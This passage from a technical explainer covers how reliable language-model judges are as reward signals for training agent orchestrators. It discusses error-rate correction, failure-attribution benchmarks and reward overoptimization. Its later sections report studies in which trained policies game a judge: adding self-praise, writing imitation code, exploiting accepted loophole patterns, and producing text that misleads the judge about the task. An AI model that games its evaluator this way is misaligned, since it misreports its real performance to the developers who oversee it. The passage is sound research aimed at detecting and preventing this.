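| Share of all rollouts accepted | 27% | 11.7% |
| Precision | 70% | 16% |
| Agreement with people | 91% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The judge is equally good in both columns. But if a developer trained an orchestrator to imitate the accepted runs, three in ten of the examples from the easier tasks would be failures, as would five in six of those from the harder tasks.

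Plain agreement with people hides this difference. Cohen's kappa reveals it by correcting for chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the verdicts would match if the judge accepted the same share of reports at random. On the easier tasks it is 0.20 × 0.27 + 0.80 × 0.73, or about 0.64. On the harder ones it is 0.87, because people and the judge both reject nearly all reports. A judge that rejected every report would agree with people on 98% of the harder rollouts but have a kappa of 0.

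### Correcting a measured success rate

If the error rates are known, a developer can work backwards from the share of rollouts the judge accepts to the share that succeed:

accepted share = TPR × success rate + FPR × (1 − success rate)

success rate = (accepted share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If the judge accepts 27% of attempts, the corrected success rate is (0.27 − 0.10) ÷ 0.85, or 20%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. Without the correction, the judge in the example overstates success rates below two-thirds and understates higher ones. It also makes improvements look smaller, so a true rise from 20% to 40% appears as a rise from 27% to 44%.

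The error rates are also estimates. If people label 100 right and 100 wrong reports, the standard error of the FPR is 3 percentage points. When the true success rate is 20%, the 95% range for the corrected rate is then about 14% to 26%. When the true rate is 2%, the range is zero to about 9%, and estimating the FPR as 12% instead of 10% would make the corrected rate negative.

Lee and colleagues show how to divide the labels between right and wrong reports to narrow the range. For this judge, when it accepts 27% of reports, their rule is to label nearly four wrong reports for every right one, which cuts the margin from 5.6 points to 4.7.

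Human labels alone can give an estimate as precise as the corrected one, or more so. If people labelled 200 rollouts drawn at random and the developer ignored the judge, the standard error at a true rate of 20% would be 2.8 points, about the same as with the evenly divided sample. At a true rate of 2%, it would be 1.0 point, compared with 3.5 for the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to beat direct use of the human labels. The judge is still needed to reward each rollout in training, but it is a poor way to measure progress on hard tasks.

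The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled sample as on the outputs it will score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points. The gap between TPR and FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

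For the purpose of testing a judge, an orchestrator is a different model after training than it was before. Relying on the judge's error rates from before training may therefore lead to a confident but wrong estimate of how much the orchestrator has improved.

Separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence in Fiedler's case, but the resulting range was too wide to be useful. Another estimator, PPI++, did better:

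success rate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. The estimate put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. It also needs labelled outputs from each model.

No formula helps when a judge reports almost no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in customer-transaction agents. The paper points out that, without human data, a reported failure rate of 0% from such a judge sets no limit on the true rate.

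### Why the pattern of errors matters

A judge whose accepted rollouts are mostly failures can still train an orchestrator in the right direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain this with a quantity called Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

When the judge returns 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, the average reward is the TPR for successes and the FPR for failures. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap between their average advantages is J ÷ σ. The example judge has a J of 0.85. In a large group with a 20% success rate, its gap is 1.9, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. At a 2% success rate, its gap is 2.6, compared with 7.1. The example judge therefore preserves about three-quarters of the perfect judge's gap on the easier tasks and little more than a third on the harder ones.

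If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η sets the learning speed, Rad and colleagues derive

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Training makes wrong answers rarer if the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is higher than its false positive rate (FPR), and more common if it is lower. If the two are equal, the policy drifts without direction. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. The theory predicts that as long as J (TPR minus FPR) is positive, the judge's errors slow learning but don't change the final result.

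This prediction requires some demanding assumptions. The judge's errors must be random, depending only on whether the rollout is right. The policy must sometimes produce a right answer, or there is nothing to reinforce, and training must run long enough. The basic equation also leaves out GRPO's limit on each policy update and its penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards and finds that random errors often lower the final result when training time is limited. In the Python experiment with J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with the rewards reversed on 40% of mathematics questions,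 only about 4 points below training on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

As with majority voting, random errors largely cancel out over many rollouts. If the example judge accepts failed reports at random, making a failed report longer or citing more sources doesn't improve its chance of being accepted.

Now suppose the judge accepts every wrong report that includes a table of sources and rejects every other wrong report. If a tenth of the wrong reports have such a table, the FPR is still 10% and J is still 0.85. But a wrong report with a table gets a reward of 1, while a right report gets 0.95 on average, so training makes the table more common. Once every wrong report has one, the FPR is 100% and J is −0.05.

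*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how a checker's errors affect training, using arithmetic problems and a checker that was exact apart from one planted fault. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format, and training was only slower. When it accepted near misses, the false positive rate (FPR) rose to almost 100% by about step 50 and progress stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

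A pattern is dangerous only if the policy can learn to produce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with weak software tests that accepted some faulty programs. As the theory of random errors predicts, the share of false acceptances did not grow during training. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks the researchers could identify in advance. An average over all tasks would have hidden this concentration.

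Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for agents. Of the 46 studies they collected that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. A true positive rate above the false positive rate is therefore only a minimum requirement for an orchestrator's judge.

### Finding the agent and the step

A judge that rewards individual decisions also has to find the one that caused a failure. In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this, with failures from 127 agent teams. It defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers gave a judge the whole log at once, revealed it step by step, or had the judge repeatedly choose which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

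*Seeing the Whole Elephant* reported higher figures in 2026 on a new benchmark, TraceElephant, which contains 220 failed runs of three systems. Who&When records only what the agents wrote, but TraceElephant also includes the instructions and messages they received. A judge that could search the full record identified the agent that caused the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Letting it rerun the system from suspicious points raised accuracy to 66.7% for agents and 33.3% for steps. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. The judge also had the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, its accuracy on the full record was 59.1% and 26.1%.

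A developer who trains an orchestrator usually has the full record, so the TraceElephant scores are more relevant. They are still low for a process reward. If training penalised the step the best method picked, two in three penalties would fall on a step that the annotators did not consider decisive.

But the annotators of different benchmarks would also choose different steps. Suppose the search agent returns injury figures instead of death figures at step 4, the coding agent uses them at step 6, and the checking agent, whose job is to compare figures with sources, approves the result at step 9.

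| Benchmark | Rule for the decisive error | Blame in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Earliest error whose correction would bring success | Search agent, step 4 |
| TraceElephant | Point where the team misses its chance to recover | Checking agent, step 9 |
| MP-Bench | Every step that an expert marks, ranked by number of experts | Possibly both |
| BLAME | Component in which researchers planted the fault | Search agent, if they planted it there |

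A process reward based on the Who&When rule would train the search agent to read column headings, while one based on the TraceElephant rule would train the checking agent to check them. Both aims are reasonable, and the developer has to choose one before measuring a judge's accuracy.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) introduces the benchmark MP-Bench. Three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which steps caused the failure. One expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The researchers argue that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered much of what the experts had marked.

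Some "errors" in the older scores were indeed defensible answers. But accepting more answers and allowing more attempts both make a match easier, and a training reward still has to assign a definite number to each step. One way to do this is to scale the penalty by the experts' votes, so a step that all three marked could receive the full penalty and a step that only one marked could receive a third of it.

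Planting faults avoids this disagreement, because the researchers know where each fault began. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) built the BLAME benchmark this way in *POIROT*, using a rehabilitation system and a trading system, with up to 12 agents. They also replaced the single judge with the agents themselves, each of which reviewed its own part in the run and then voted privately on what had failed. This beat a single judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50 points. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one, and questioning one another did not fix this.

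These votes were used to diagnose finished runs, not to train agents. If the votes determined rewards, an agent could raise its own reward by blaming another agent, so the result may not hold in training.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses several models to improve one judge. The judge proposes an agent and a step, other evaluators review the proposal, and their answers count in proportion to their stated confidence. The judge then learns from the whole exchange. Xia and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on Who&When and a second benchmark. Neither the judge's first proposal nor the evaluators' vote was accurate enough alone, so most of the benefit came from the additional training.

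### When two judges agree

Agreement between judges is much easier to measure than agreement with people, so developers may be tempted to use it as a substitute. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Seven agents built prediction models from synthetic data, and each task contained a shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then decided whether each submitted solution had exploited the shortcut or otherwise gained a misleading score.

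The two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.87. A third judge from another company agreed with them about as often. On one of the three tasks, where the data contained no real pattern to learn, the two judges agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was only 0.52. Both cleared most runs of that task, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

People labelled 31 runs, chosen mainly because they were difficult or because the two judges disagreed. Excluding unclear cases left 25 runs, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them. The judges agreed on 23 of the 25, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 18 of those. A developer who trusted their agreement would therefore have accepted five verdicts that people rejected.

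These cases do not measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs, which is probably higher, and Prasad and colleagues present them only as an audit of difficult cases. With 23 cases, the 95% range for the shared verdict is wide, from about 58% to 90%. But a developer most needs a second opinion on difficult cases, and the judges' agreement was weak evidence in these.

Shared errors are the likely reason. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

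### Benchmarks of agent runs

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) tests judges on runs by web agents. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, caused unwanted side effects, or repeated actions unnecessarily. In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* used 292 of these runs to compare general language models with Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities for specific questions. About 32% of the runs succeeded.

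The general models had a precision of 77% to 89% but accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Kev-4B accepted 88.0% of them, with a precision of 65.3%. These figures imply that it also accepted about 22% of the failed runs, so its J is about 0.66 (0.88 − 0.22). No general model's J could exceed 0.65, because none accepted more than 65% of the successful runs. If the errors were random, Kev-4B would give the strongest training signal despite being the least precise judge. But it would also reward a policy for far more failed runs, so the choice of judge depends on whether those wrongful acceptances follow a pattern that the policy could learn.

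Every judge reliably detected repeated actions but had trouble with side effects. Kev-4B flagged none of the side effects at the usual threshold of 0.5. Only 19 runs in the sample had side effects, so the exact scores are uncertain. For an orchestrator, a side effect could be a sub-agent overwriting a shared file, and a judge that misses it would give the run full reward.

Later benchmarks test other parts of a judge's work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers phone agents, and its annotators also recorded whether each task was possible and whether the agent took an efficient route. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that, like ProRe, can use tools and inspect the environment after a run.

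*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) has judges choose the better of two runs, one of which may be a plausible near miss. Even strong models struggled with these comparisons. Language-model judges that compared pairs became much less accurate on the longest inputs, those above 32,000 tokens, while the accuracy of reward models that scored one run at a time declined more steadily. Agent runs are often far longer than 32,000 tokens, so a judge that does well on short runs needs to be tested separately on runs as long as the ones it will score.

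### A test before training

A developer can combine these lessons in a test that takes a few hundred labels. People who can't see the judge's verdicts should label a random sample of fresh outputs from the policy about to be trained. Difficult cases are worth labelling too, but in a separate sample, because mixing them in would distort the error rates. The developer should also count how often the judge returns no valid verdict.

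Old outputs from another model are a poor substitute for outputs from the orchestrator being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% from a strong one. If a stronger orchestrator is available, testing the judge on its outputs can give an early indication of how well the judge will work later in training.

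The developer should calculate the error rates separately for hard tasks. The same verifier wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. At a 2% success rate, 200 random rollouts contain about four successes, which is too few to estimate a TPR. The developer can add correct reports written by people or a stronger system, though the judge may score these differently because of their style.

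Developers can use deliberately flawed outputs to test whether the judge catches errors that the policy still rarely makes. For example, they can take a correct speed-limit report and replace the death figures with injury figures, remove a city, or cite a page that doesn't contain the figure. They can also test the judge on an empty report and on a long, confident one that never answers the question. If the judge scores individual steps, they can plant an error in a trace and check whether the judge finds it. They can use correct reports with unusual wording or formatting to test whether the judge wrongly rejects good work.

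Even if the judge rejects all 100 planted reports of one kind, its true FPR on that kind could still be about 3%. On tasks with a 2% success rate, a judge with a 3% FPR and a 95% TPR would have a precision of only 39%. Planted outputs also cover only the faults the developer thought of.

The last part is a small training run, which is necessary because a judge's accuracy on a fixed sample is a poor guide to which errors a policy will exploit. The tasks should have reference answers hidden from the judge, so that a program can measure true success alongside the judge's reward. A comparison run with random rewards is also useful, because an improvement alone does not show that the judge works. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Repeating the run with different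 random seeds, and with a second base model if possible, helps separate the judge's effect from luck.

Suppose that during such a run, the share of reports the example judge accepts rises from 27% to 44%. With the original error rates, this would mean the success rate had doubled from 20% to 40%. If the success rate measured against the reference answers is only 25%, and the TPR is still 95%, the FPR must have risen from 10% to 27%. The developer should then read the wrongly accepted reports and look for what they have in common before training further.

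## How training exploits a judge's errors

A judge's false-positive rate can rise during training even if the judge doesn't change, because GRPO reinforces any report that scores well, including wrong ones the judge accepts.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

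score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of a judge's score that depends on features of the text other than its quality, such as a confident tone. Each of these features moves the score in the same direction whenever it appears. Noise is the part that varies randomly between evaluations of the same text.

Suppose half of the orchestrator's speed-limit reports are right, worth 1 point, and half are wrong, worth 0. One in ten of each kind ends with a paragraph praising the report's thoroughness, and the judge adds 0.5 for that paragraph. Noise is left out for now. A developer keeps the highest-scoring report out of every eight, trains the orchestrator to write each kind of report as often as it appears among those kept, then repeats the process.

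| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reports | 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| Reports with self-praise | 10% | 34% | 96% |

At the start, self-praise is equally common in correct and incorrect reports, so it doesn't indicate quality. The first round selects mainly for quality, but self-praise also becomes more common. By the second round, almost every report is correct, so the remaining differences in score come almost entirely from the judge's bias toward self-praise.

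Writing the paragraph takes no steps away from other work, so quality doesn't fall in this example. It would fall if the orchestrator used its last steps to write the paragraph instead of calling the checking agent. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true quality stalls or drops.

GRPO moves the policy in smaller steps than this, but its advantage depends on the same total score. Noise in that score largely cancels out during training. It does more harm when a developer picks the highest-scoring of eight reports, because noise tends to have raised the picked report's score.

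### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring these trends requires knowing the true quality of many thousands of outputs, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the scores from both models. Some experiments used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n, which picks the answer that the proxy scores highest out of n.

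The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while and then fell, an effect that Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. For best-of-n, they found that the gold score follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls back to 0 when d is 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so the peak in this example occurs when choosing among about 148 answers. In reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

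Random error alone can't produce the fall. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, then

expected quality above average = score above average × V_quality ÷ (V_quality + V_error)

where V is the variance. If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, a report that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.6 points better. If the error has four times the variance, the report is only 0.4 points better. In both cases a higher score still predicts a better report, so the gold score would rise too slowly but would never turn down.

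Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In the speed-limit example, reports with more sources may well have been better in the training pairs, so a reward model learns to give credit for each source. Training then produces reports with sixty sources, most of them irrelevant, and a higher source count no longer indicates a better report.

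Using larger proxies and training them on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the damage from overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy didn't overoptimize sooner. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its initial version had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

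Collecting more comparisons raises the achievable gain slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling for the gain from M comparisons when the policy may move by a divergence of at most K. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs, so the best output anyone can pick with them is the best of those 2M. If output quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M random draws is on average at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is about 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The divergence sets a second ceiling of √(2K), and the lower of the two applies. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimization can't increase the achievable gain and risks reducing it.

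In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score each proxy could reach grew about as the theory predicts. The exact shape of that growth is not certain, because for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well as the theory's formula. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing outputs rather than training a policy.

Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to show a policy actively manipulating the proxy, because their models were too weak to do so. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

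### Outputs that deceive the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with language-model judges and found manipulation of this kind. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges wrote an analysis first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning.

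Each judge then supplied the GRPO reward for policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The tasks were general instructions without checkable answers. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out instructions but was not used in the GRPO training.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely hacking the reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their score from the gold judge fell. With a larger judge, the gold judge's score peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and none prevented reward hacking. Giving a non-reasoning judge rubrics that the gold judge had written for each instruction didn't prevent it either.

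With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one Llama policy and found that it consistently avoided the task and wrote text that misled the judge about what the task required and how well the answer had met it. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed this and concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about outputs crafted to win high scores, and rewriting the instructions to target this policy's strategy didn't help.

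The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, did even better on this benchmark than the first, whose judge assessed one answer at a time.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
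| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An 8-billion-parameter model came close to o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, by giving deceptive answers. This weakens the case for using a second judge to confirm an improvement. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share a weakness that another company's judge would not have. The policies trained from the two Qwen models also did less well on this benchmark.

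Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers gave no hint of any of this. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| Reasoning, 4B, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | low |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | high, through deception |
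| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | high |

Of the five judges, the one with the best agreement was exploited by the policy in the usual way. The last two judges differed from the rest in having learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Judges that had learned from brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to worse reward hacking than those that had learned from analyses of about 980 tokens.

A plausible explanation is that the last two judges learned to reject the simple tricks that fool a non-reasoning judge but also learned to make the gold judge's errors. The policy would then have been left with only the exploits that also fooled the gold judge. If so, training a judge to imitate a stronger one removes the failures that the stronger judge can detect and leaves the others, which are worse for a developer who relies on the stronger judge to catch failures.

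### Adding a known bias to a judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it's hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang and colleagues built a testbed, CHERRL, that adds a single known bias. One judge scores each output against a rubric, and another checks whether the output contains a chosen feature. The training reward is

reward = rubric score + α × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

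with α at 0.5 in the main experiments. The rubric score serves as the measure of quality, although the judge that gives it presumably has biases of its own.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. On each, they tested four judge biases, which favoured particular words, kind wishes to the reader, self-praise and a fixed output format. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were kind wishes on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench.

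They date the start of exploitation to the step at which the gap between the training reward and the rubric score is above one threshold and the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the feature is above another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The last column gives results on a separate test of the same skill as the training data.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Test score |
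|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | none | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | none | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | kind wishes | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

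Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on the first test and 42.8 on the second. All three biases on VerInstruct therefore left the model worse at following instructions than it had been. On HealthBench, the biases toward kind wishes and particular words erased most of the improvement that unbiased training gave, and the bias toward self-praise left the model below its starting score. Self-praise took hold last on both datasets but did the most damage, so a bias that appears late is not necessarily less harmful.

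Some of these models hardly declined on Arena-Hard. The VerInstruct model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards the same features.

They separate two properties of a bias. Discoverability is how soon the policy finds it, and they link this to the odds ratio in the table:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful outputs ÷ odds of the feature in unsuccessful outputs

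Suppose 20% of successful reports contain a long list of sources (odds of 0.25), compared with 10% of unsuccessful ones (odds of 0.11). The odds ratio is 2.25. Because this is above 1, any training that rewards real success will also make long lists more common, and a judge that overrates them will make them more common still. If the ratio is below 1, as for self-praise, rewarding real success makes the feature less common.

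Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. On each dataset, the biases took hold in exactly the order the ratios predict. But there were only six runs, and the ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is. A feature found in one output in a thousand can have an odds ratio of 1 and still give training very little to reinforce. The researchers suggest that rarity explains why two settings showed no exploitation.

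Exploitability is how quickly the shortcut spreads after the policy has found it. The shortcut spread rapidly in every exploited setting except the fixed format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs. Changing α from 0.3 to 1.0 barely affected this. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A stronger model could probably produce the format easily, so a shortcut that spreads slowly in a small policy may spread quickly in a large one.

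### Predicting which flaw the policy finds

A developer who has tested a judge with flawed outputs may know of a dozen patterns that it wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show how to predict which one a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

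exposure = responses per training step × share containing the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern

With 256 responses per step, two patterns might compare as follows:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 4% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Rewarded responses per step | 6.2 | 2.3 |

Exposure predicts that the policy will exploit pattern A first, because pattern A earns a reward nearly three times as often as pattern B. A test of the judge alone would instead identify pattern B as the worse flaw.

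Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for 300 steps on the verdicts of a judge that compared each answer with the reference answer. Some judges accepted a lone bracket or a bare assertion that the answer was correct, even though they had the reference answer. The researchers collected 14 such patterns from earlier work and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them.

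The policy almost never wrote these patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues mixed them into a short round of fine-tuning beforehand, at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated the amounts so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily judges accepted it, then sampled 4,000 responses to measure the resulting frequencies. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test outputs in which it fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive evaluations.

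Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. Six additional runs used only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. In four more, a fixed rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had patched that flaw. Each cell gives the number of runs in which a measure picked the first exploited pattern:

| Measure | Main runs (12) | Two-pattern runs (6) | Masked runs (4) |
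|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Frequency alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In five of the main runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. Exposure also roughly predicts the step at which exploitation begins. The two were close to inversely proportional, since a pattern had to be rewarded a few hundred times before it took hold. On the fitted curve, pattern A would take hold around step 43 and pattern B around step 119, if no other pattern took hold first. These estimates have a margin of error of a factor of about 1.9 in either direction.

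The masked runs suggest that patching flaws one at a time does little to prevent exploitation. In both runs that blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, training still exploited the same pattern as before. Blocking the exploited pattern itself shifted exploitation to another pattern and delayed it by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Overall accuracy was no better at predicting which judge the policy would exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and the model its developers built it from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

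### Why hard prompts lead to exploitation

When Lyu and colleagues ran the same judges and starting policies on easy problems, no run led to exploitation. The way GRPO calculates advantage explains most of the difference, because an accepted response gets a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in its group. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted response had an advantage of about 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones.

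Rejected responses count as well, because they lower the probability of a pattern. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, and leaving out the small correction for group size, a pattern's advantage is (false-positive rate − q) ÷ √(q × (1 − q)), where q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. For the two invented patterns this gives:

| | Hard problems (q = 0.21) | Easy problems (q = 0.64) |
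|---|---|---|
| Pattern A (0.61) | +0.98 | −0.06 |
| Pattern B (0.90) | +1.69 | +0.54 |

On easy problems, the judge accepts ordinary answers slightly more often than pattern A, so training discourages pattern A. The same formula explains the one masked run in which exposure failed. In that run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and all responses 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

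The average, q, also shifts as exploitation spreads, approaching 0.61 once pattern A fills most groups. An honest attempt at a hard problem, with a 21% chance of acceptance, then has an average advantage of about −0.8, so training removes such attempts. Pattern B still has a positive advantage and can become dominant if the policy still produces it. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the first dominant pattern had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. Exposure measured before training predicts which pattern dominates first, but not which patterns replace it.

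Lyu and colleagues drew the hard and easy problems from different mixtures of sources, but the difference in acceptance remained when they looked at problems from one source. A more serious limit is that they planted the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy contained any of them, and the three control runs without planting showed no exploitation. The experiments therefore show which flaw a small policy learns to exploit when it can already produce several, but not how a policy comes to write something it has never written before. Liu and colleagues' policies needed at least 700 steps before their gold scores rose sharply, and a sample from the starting model would probably have contained nothing like the outputs that eventually deceived the judge.

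### Exposure in an agent team

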